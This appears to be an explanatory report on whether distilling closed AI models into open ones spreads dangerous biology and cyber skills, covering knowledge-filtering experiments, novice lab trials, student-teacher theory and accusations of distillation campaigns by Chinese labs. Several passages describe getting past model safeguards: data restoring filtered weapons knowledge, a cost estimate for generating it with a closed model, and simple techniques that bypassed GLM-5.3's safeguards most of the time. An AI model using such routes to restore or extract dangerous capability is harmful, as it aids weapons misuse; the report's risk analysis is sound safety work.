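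Reasoning about experiments means working out what a result shows, why something failed and what to try next. A teacher can supply worked examples of this, and in mathematics a small number of worked examples improved models substantially. But even the best teachers are still weak at choosing what to try next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, hid what the laboratory did next and asked five leading agents to choose. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, but they rarely chose the right next step.

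Models do much better when someone has already framed the problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Everyday laboratory work is messier, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* mentions failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built on published figures may miss. Answers collected by asking a closed model clear questions would probably miss them too.

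Hands-on skill includes keeping samples free of contamination and noticing when cells look unhealthy. Text can describe these skills, but the student model's user still has to practise them in the laboratory. A robot could take over some of the work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran a program that made a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Anyone with access to such a robot can replace part of the hands-on skill with code, which a student model can learn to write from text.

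### Taking biology out of a model and putting it back

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to give a model facts it never learned. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text, and for the others they first removed documents about biology that could be misused. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of about 6,000 specialist terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference between the models came from the missing text.

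The main test was the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%, where guessing gives 25%. In a harder version, where the models did not see the four options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, no better than guessing. Filtering barely changed the average on four general tests (56.1% against 55.5%).

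The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the removed topics, including papers the test questions were based on. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They report that the filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered one.

EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the study, qualifies this result on its page for one of the retrained models, *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*. About 60% of the way through fine-tuning, the strictly filtered model scored 43.4% on the multiple-choice test, level with the unfiltered model. This may differ from the paper's result because EleutherAI chose the best of several saved versions, while the paper averages four runs. The paper still shows a lasting gap on the harder version of the test. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about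 the study, describes the filtered models as resistant rather than robust, and says they would not withstand an arbitrary amount of good data.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge. The same articles quickly undid a different safeguard, which suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. Unrelated text can apparently bring back suppressed knowledge but can't supply facts the model never learned.

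In a small experiment, O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, rewrite the removed papers with false information, hoping to make the true facts harder for a model to learn. Instead, training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Since the false information couldn't have taught the models correct biology, the researchers suspect that they had become better at exploiting clues in the test. If so, training on a teacher's biology answers could also raise a student's score without teaching it any correct biology.

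All of these models are small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the targeted knowledge more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights. Developers may be able to do more than filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with one billion weights. Fine-tuning that model to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

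### What this means for a distilled student

The 305 million tokens are about 65 times the 4.7 million in the *s1* mathematics set, so a thousand reasoning traces probably couldn't restore a whole missing subject. But the comparison may exaggerate the difficulty, because scientific papers are an inefficient way to teach facts. A teacher that answers specific questions could state the same facts more briefly and in several ways.

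O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A closed model could write such material for far less. The papers used in the fine-tuning contain roughly 150 million tokens, counting each paper once although the fine-tuning went through them twice. At the price assumed earlier of $25 per million tokens, a closed model would produce that much text for about $3,800. The harder problems would be the teacher's refusals and errors that the buyer can't detect.

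Most available student models also contain much more biological knowledge than the filtered models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6% on the same 868 questions, more than 20 points above even the unfiltered model in the experiment. Such a student already contains many of the facts, and a teacher's harmless answers might help it use them, as they seem to have done in chemistry. Filtering therefore matters most when developers do it before a model's first release.

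A student model that lacks the facts can look them up. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A student that has learned good experimental reasoning from a closed model could apply it to papers it finds online. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, though a novice might not understand the papers.

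This evidence is indirect. *Deep Ignorance* restored knowledge with scientific papers, not a teacher's answers, and the chemistry study tested the effect of biology answers only on chemical weapons tasks. A direct test would train an open model on a closed model's harmless biology answers and have experts judge its work on a more sensitive biology task. It would also need a comparison with an open-weight teacher.

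### Biology scores of open models

Existing open models might also provide evidence. American agencies accuse Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling closed models. If these developers' models did unusually well in biology, that might suggest the skill came from the closed models.

The public scores are too coarse to show what a teacher's answers can pass on in biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models on two science tests, but both mix biology with physics and chemistry. CAISI used only FrontierScience's olympiad problems, which are very different from laboratory work.

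| Model | Weights | FrontierScience (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 73.5 | 90.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 79.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 83.0 | 92.9 |

The standard errors are about 3 points on FrontierScience and 2 on GPQA Diamond, so many of these differences could be chance. CAISI also tested the models on sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models. But that test measures willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a model could score well on it with detailed but wrong answers.

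Other assessments don't fill the gap. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on general scientific knowledge, and UK AISI and CAISI (2026) focused on cyber skills when they assessed Kimi K3. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared an early version of GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was at or near the top on tests of expert knowledge and outscored all the human experts. It could therefore be a valuable teacher, but these results don't show what any student has learned.

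The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a more practical comparison. Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, had novices write plans for a biological weapon with help from either Kimi K3 or an early version of Beam, and graded the plans on 14 points. The novices who used Beam scored lower. The trial was small, the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

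Even precise biology scores could not show that distillation caused them. An open model learns biology from papers and textbooks in its original training data, and its developer may then use reinforcement learning or train it on in-house expert data or answers from open teachers. The original training data may also contain closed models' answers, as DeepSeek's did. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the closed model's answers and one without, and compare their scores. Only a model's developer has the data and intermediate versions needed to do this.

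### Better written answers and novices in the laboratory

The danger also depends on whether better answers at a computer lead to better work in a laboratory. Zhang found a fourfold gain in accuracy at a computer, but the study was small. Ten people without a technical background did the written tasks, and 47 with technical training did the programming tasks, usually one each.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a larger laboratory trial with a much less dramatic result. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading closed models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Forecasters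 had expected 27% with models and 12% without.

The models seemed to help with some of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

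These novices had the closed models themselves. A student that had recovered only part of those models' skill would presumably have helped them less.

One explanation for the weak result is that novices lacked hands-on skill, but the models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People with access to models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the conversations and found that bad advice was frequent. Their chart shows that advice became more accurate with the models of 2026. Distillation could pass on this improvement because it is in the content of the answers. New laboratory trials are needed to test whether more accurate advice would raise the completion rate, and Reflection says it has begun some.

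Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials.

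People with some training may gain more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Participants in the trial had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so its results may understate how much a student model would help a small, properly trained team.

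## When the student does better than its teacher

Most students in these experiments scored below their teachers, but a few scored higher. OpenAegis outscored GLM 5.2, the model that supplied its training runs, and a Llama model trained on harmless chemistry answers far outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one weapons task. Whether such a result means that an open model has overtaken a closed one depends on which version of the closed model it beat.

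### Which teacher did the student beat?

The easiest version to beat is the one the provider serves, with its refusals. If the model would score $h$ without refusals and refuses a share $r$ of the tasks, it scores about

$$\text{served score} = (1 - r) \, h$$

If $h$ is 80% and $r$ is 95%, the teacher scores 4%. An open model that never refuses and gets 10% right beats that before any training. This happened in the biology test described earlier, where GPT-5 refused nearly everything and scored 1.3%, while a small open model working alone scored around 30%. That gap doesn't show that the small model knows more biology.

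A helpful-only version of the teacher, which does not refuse, is a much stronger baseline. If the student beats it with the same tools and time, the student really is better at the task. Outsiders can rarely run this comparison on a closed model, because only the provider has the helpful-only version. They have to get past the refusals some other way or use a teacher with open weights.

Researchers may also compare the student with an older frontier model. Beating that model does not show that the student has caught up with its teacher, but it can still be important for safety. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that if a closed model is far beyond some dangerous level of ability, a student could reach that level without matching the closed model.

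### Why copying alone is not enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform the experts who produced its training data. If $R$ is the average score on a test, a model transcends its experts when

$$R(\text{model}) > \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

They first prove that a student can't beat its best teacher by copying perfectly. With unlimited data, the student learns to give each answer as often as its teachers do on average, so its score is the average of theirs. If its only teacher is right 40% of the time, the student is also right 40% of the time.

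A student needs more than plain imitation to outperform its teacher. Someone can select the examples it learns from, change how it chooses its answers, or give it knowledge or practice that the teacher did not supply.

### Keeping only the successes

Suppose a teacher succeeds in 40% of single tries, and a reliable checker can tell which tries succeeded. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

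$$1 - 0.6^N$$

The chance of at least one success is 78% in three tries and 92% in five. Someone who keeps only the successes has training data from the teacher and checker together, which is much better than data from the teacher alone. A student that learned this data perfectly could do in one try what the teacher needed several tries to do.

The formula assumes every task is equally hard. If the teacher succeeds 70% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, its average is still 40%, but more tries help less. Checker mistakes also limit the result. The table's last column assumes equally hard tasks and a checker that accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, with one accepted answer chosen at random.

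| Tries | Reliable checker, equal tasks (%) | Reliable checker, easy and hard tasks (%) | Checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 78 | 62 | 73 |
| 5 | 92 | 70 | 83 |
| 10 | 99 | 83 | 87 |

Real tasks vary greatly in difficulty, which limits how much repeated tries help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Llama model that solves an average of 27% of 128 mathematics problems per try. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The success rates measured for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Even so, repeated tries can make up for a weaker model. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an open model's score on a set of real software problems rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. The best single-try score of any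 model was then 43%.

The last column levels off at 87% however many tries the teacher gets. If $p$ is the teacher's success rate and the checker accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The number of tries does not appear in it. On a hard task with a success rate of 10%, only 53% of the answers the same checker accepted would be correct. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that among programming solutions that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. They warn that training data selected this way will contain such errors too.

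These calculations describe the data, but a student may not learn all of it. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what a student learns, using a model with 4 billion weights as its own teacher. The model wrote solutions to 1,500 programming problems, then trained on ones that passed every test. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 25.5%. On 96 problems it had never solved, its success rate rose by about 3 points, so training on the selected solutions did slightly more than make it reliable at what it could already do.

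A further experiment varied the share of correct solutions while keeping the total number fixed. The gain was 7.4 points when all the solutions were correct, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were. Discarding three-quarters of the correct solutions to each problem made almost no difference, so a checker that rejects many correct solutions does less harm than one that accepts many incorrect ones.

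Other experiments suggest that checking matters less. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained programming agents on recorded runs and found that strict checking had minimal effect on the results. They argue that a run can teach a student to find its way around a large program even if the final change is wrong. The two findings are compatible if a student weaker than its teacher can learn useful habits from failed runs, whereas a model that learns from itself already has those habits. But Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, improved several models by training them on their own unchecked programs. Their choice of settings for how randomly the model picked its words may have partly substituted for checking.

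### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, a model outperforms the experts it learned from by choosing its most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose again that a teacher is right 40% of the time on some question, and that it gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A student that has learned these frequencies and always gives the most common answer will be right every time, without any checker. If the teacher instead gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the student will always be wrong.

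A student can therefore outperform the experts it learns from only if their mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on chess games between players below a certain rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached about 1500 when they chose their most likely moves, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. The researchers attribute this to weak players blundering in many different ways, so that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random errors, while players rated up to 1500 vary less. They also say the result shows only that errors were removed, not that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

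With a single teacher, the student's advantage is smaller than it looks, because anyone can also ask the teacher the same question many times and take the most common answer. A student can gain more from several teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model that learned invented facts from 100 simulated experts got more than 80% of them right, though each expert was right about only 20%. A model can also benefit from experts who specialise in different subjects, provided they write mostly about what they know, and it can sometimes combine facts that no single expert had all of.

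Real AI teachers' errors are less independent than those of simulated experts. Iyengar reports that two small models from different companies tended to fail on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. For the Llama model in his example, majority voting levelled off near 43% accuracy, although the model produced a correct answer to 98% of the problems when given enough tries. A perfect checker would add roughly 55 percentage points by picking out those correct answers.

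### When the student already knows more

A student can also do better because it starts out more capable than its teacher. In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model in nearly every setting. How far they closed the gap between the teacher's performance and their own full ability depended on the task. On chess puzzles, students closed almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers and more than 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually closed about 10%.

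A student can do better than its teacher only if it already has the skill in some form and the teacher's errors are hard to copy. With unlimited training data, the student would learn to reproduce those errors exactly, and in some of the experiments its accuracy on the true answers began to fall before it had gone through the data once. Training the student to keep its own confident answers, even when the teacher's differed, raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% where the difference in size between student and teacher was greatest.

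*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a mathematical result that fits this. Under certain assumptions,

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

where the disagreement is how far the student's answers remain from the teacher's after training. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no disagreement, so the formula guarantees no improvement.

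Closed teachers are usually stronger than open students, so students outperforming their teachers probably explains few cases of dangerous distillation. It could happen when a capable open model learns from an older or more specialised closed one.

### Practice and specialisation

Reinforcement learning can take a student beyond its teacher's ability, but it needs successful attempts to reward. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will solve fewer than 1% of tasks in eight attempts each, which leaves almost nothing to reward. If distillation first raises its success rate to 10%, it will solve 57% of equally hard tasks in eight attempts each. Distillation can therefore be valuable even when it leaves the student well below the teacher, because it makes later reinforcement learning possible.

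In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a related method to train one student from several specialist teachers, and it outperformed all of them in mathematics and programming. They made the teachers by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own base model, then pushed the student further in the direction that training had moved the teachers. The method needs the teachers' probabilities for each token, which a closed model's API rarely provides.

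A student needs less access to its teacher if it specialises. Shen and colleagues trained a 32B student on about 8,000 of a teacher's runs on a single large program, for about \$1,300, and it matched the teacher on that program. Training on twice as many runs from other programs was not enough to match it. The student had learned much of the program's code in training, whereas the teacher had to read it afresh each time. The researchers say that students can generally exceed their teachers only modestly without reinforcement learning.

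### What OpenAegis and the chemistry result show

Yang and colleagues tested every model on CyberGym with the same tools and one hour per task. OpenAegis solved 58.1% of the tasks, its teacher GLM 5.2 solved 43.3%, and the larger open-weight Kimi K2.7 solved 51.7%. This is the best evidence here that a student can actually be more capable than its teacher at a task. GLM 5.2 has open weights, so a provider's filters can't explain its lower score, though it may still have refused some tasks.

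Selection and specialisation probably both contributed, since OpenAegis trained only on security material and on runs that passed the checks. It also learned from the written guide that GLM 5.2 used while producing those runs. With the guide, GLM 5.2 scored 46.5%, which narrows the difference to 11.6 points. But it had only 15 minutes per attempt in that test, and might have come closer with a full hour. The score is an average over five attempts, and Yang and colleagues don't report the share of tasks that GLM 5.2 solved at least once, which would show how much of the difference selection alone could explain.

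The overlap between the training tasks and the test, discussed earlier, could also have helped OpenAegis but not its teacher. Because the teacher was an open model, the result shows that a student can outperform its teacher, but not that any open model has outperformed the best closed ones.

In the chemistry study, the student beat an older frontier model, not its own teacher. Llama learned from a newer closed model, and on one task it improved by nearly twice the original gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its refusals (a PGR of about 180%). Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that students trained this way do not yet match frontier models.

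PGR can be high just because the two models started out close, but they say the student significantly outperformed the older model on this task. Across all eight tasks, the student nearly matched a model that had been among the best less than a year earlier.

### Without a reliable checker

Much of biology has no automatic checker, and an AI judge is a poor substitute, as the planted mistakes in the chemistry study showed. Suppose a judge accepted every right answer and half of the wrong ones. If the teacher was right 40% of the time, 57% of the accepted answers would be correct, but if it was right 10% of the time, only 18% would be.

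Asking more judges may not fix this weakness, which reinforcement learning shares. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority vote among judges could make the accepted answers less accurate on that set, though not on GPQA, which includes biology questions.

Averaging needs no checker, but it works best for questions with short answers that a program can compare. Two long laboratory procedures are rarely identical, so it is hard to tell what the majority recommends. Models trained on the same scientific papers may also share gaps and errors.

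A student can still learn a great deal when no one checks its teacher's answers. The chemistry students improved even though no one checked whether Claude's answers would work. But their performance was getting closer to Claude's, and there is much less reason to expect a student to surpass its teacher without such checks. In biology, the most likely exceptions are computational problems with known answers and narrow subjects in which the student also learns from good papers.

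A developer could check the teacher's answers with real experiments, but if the teacher is right 40% of the time, collecting 1,000 working procedures would take about 2,500 laboratory tests. A large company or a state might manage that, but a small team probably could not.

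## Large-scale collection of closed-model outputs by AI companies

An AI company with a large budget can collect far more of a closed model's answers than any of these experiments used. American developers and government agencies say that several Chinese companies have done so. These companies publish the weights of many of their own models.

### The accusations and the evidence for them

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which broke down the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026 by company.

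| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills the company reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, steering clear of censored political topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

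Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that other firms had seen some of the same actors. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

These claims are specific, but outsiders can't check them because the announcement doesn't include the underlying logs. Even complete logs would show only what a company collected, not what it trained on or how much its models improved.

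Other American developers have made similar complaints. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Lawfare mentions a Google case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic has since accused Alibaba as well.

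In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer that distillation is this important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it.

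Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. DeepSeek released updates to V3 throughout 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with a permissive licence, so distilling it needs no special access. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though they don't refute its main charge.

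At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, which began in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

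### Coding and tool use, with no mention of biology

Anthropic's list of skills doesn't include biology or offensive hacking, and neither do the advisory's entries for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun. Those entries cover software engineering, mathematics, reasoning, agents, legal work, creative writing and customer service, which a company would want for a commercial product. "Reasoning" could include questions about biology, but the accusers don't say that it did.

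General coding and agent skills could still matter for cyberattacks. Repairing software and breaking into a network both require an agent to navigate unfamiliar code, run commands, interpret errors and follow a plan over many steps. It is uncertain how much these skills transfer. In the Cyber-Zero study, an existing 32B model trained on ordinary software repair did worse on security exercises than a general model of the same size. A much larger model might generalise better, particularly if its developer continues training it with reinforcement learning.

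Two of the accused companies have made open-weight models with strong cyber skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build working attacks from start to finish without human help. Coding data from American models may have contributed to these skills, but the public evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of the companies' own engineering and training.

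### Denials from China

The Chinese government denies the accusations and defends distillation. In a July statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond.

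Chinese officials were somewhat more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave the most specific reply. He said Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation political and said that a model's output is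 not under copyright.

Fifteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, but it might be long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. The dates therefore rule out Fable 5 as the main source of Kimi K3's ability, but not as a minor one. Xian's reply does not address the 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models. The September advisory repeats the claim about Fable 5 without explaining how Moonshot could have used the data in time.

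### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement of distillation's effect. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is now common in Chinese industry. But the documents can't show how good the models would have been without it.

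Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, used Anthropic's figures to try to estimate the effect. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, was 20 billion tokens. He concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though he doubts that it was a crucial factor. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length, since 1,000 tokens per exchange would give only about 16 billion, less than the Olmo 3 set.

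Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calling the effect "oversold". Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a teacher's answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that the starting point isn't strictly necessary, although the base model had already been trained on OpenAI models' answers from the web. Beren and Lambert both use other models' outputs in their own work, so they have some stake in the question, as the American companies do.

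If American companies managed to cut off access completely, Chinese developers would probably still recover. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, since large technology firms have more data of their own. Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay local experts to write training examples, which would be slower and more expensive.

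These sceptics are mainly discussing whether distillation explains the rise of Chinese AI, and their view doesn't rule out a large effect on a particular skill. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, but he writes that a company without its own training process for a skill can get a massive boost from a small amount of a leading model's output. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* uses the example of a physics test on which American models are far ahead, and a first set of their answers could get a student model started. A dangerous skill that a student model has barely been trained on resembles the physics case more than general progress. But Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so the useful answers needn't come from a closed one.

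### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic has warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards, and Kratsios made a similar claim in a White House memorandum from April. He wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to ASIS International. Classifiers and account checks don't pass to a student model because they aren't part of the teacher's answers. Refusals can pass, however, and Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became more cautious.

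Whether a student model learns the teacher's refusals probably depends on what data the company collects. Lambert explains that some Chinese models call themselves Claude because fine-tuning picks up patterns that recur in the teacher's text. A student would learn refusals the same way if the data contained many of them, but millions of exchanges about coding and tool use probably contain few. The developer would then have to train the student to refuse. For this kind of data, Anthropic's conclusion is plausible even if nobody deliberately removes refusals.

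Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for any of the accused companies' models with and without a closed model's answers in the training data. The closest measurement is Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, in which Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Z.ai had said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). The test shows that these protections were weak, but not that distillation weakened them.

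### What the American government has done

In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of distillation attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later, the White House issued the memorandum, in which it promised to share more information with American developers, help them detect unauthorised extraction and look for ways to hold offenders accountable (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*, 2026). It also accepted in the memorandum that distilled models do not match the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports.

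In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect leading models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions could follow within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. The September advisory recommends that companies detect suspicious use, alter their responses to suspected distillers and share what they learn.

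Sanctions and public lists may influence a large company that needs foreign customers, chips or investors, although Lawfare doubts that the April plan will frighten Chinese developers. These measures would have little effect on a small anonymous team that wants one dangerous skill.

### How small a harmful collection could be

The published experiments used far less data than the campaigns that Anthropic reported, which total about 16.55 million exchanges. The table compares several of the experiments with these campaigns. It includes a Chinese university project from the Reuters review, which selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

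| Collection | Answers or exchanges | Share of the reported total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final set in *s1* (mathematics) | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| Chinese university project | 5,000 | 0.03 |
| Largest set in the chemistry study | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| Full pool in *s1* | 59,000 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek's reported use of Claude | 150,000 | 0.9 |

The reported campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account. The significant gain in the chemistry study came from 1,000 examples, only about one and a half times that number.

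Anthropic lists three signs of a distillation campaign: very large volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. A collection of a few thousand answers would lack the volume. Its prompts might still be repetitive and narrow, but so are those of many ordinary customers, such as a company that asks the same question about thousands of documents. A provider that looked mainly for volume would probably miss such a collection, so providers would have to detect it from the subject of the questions.

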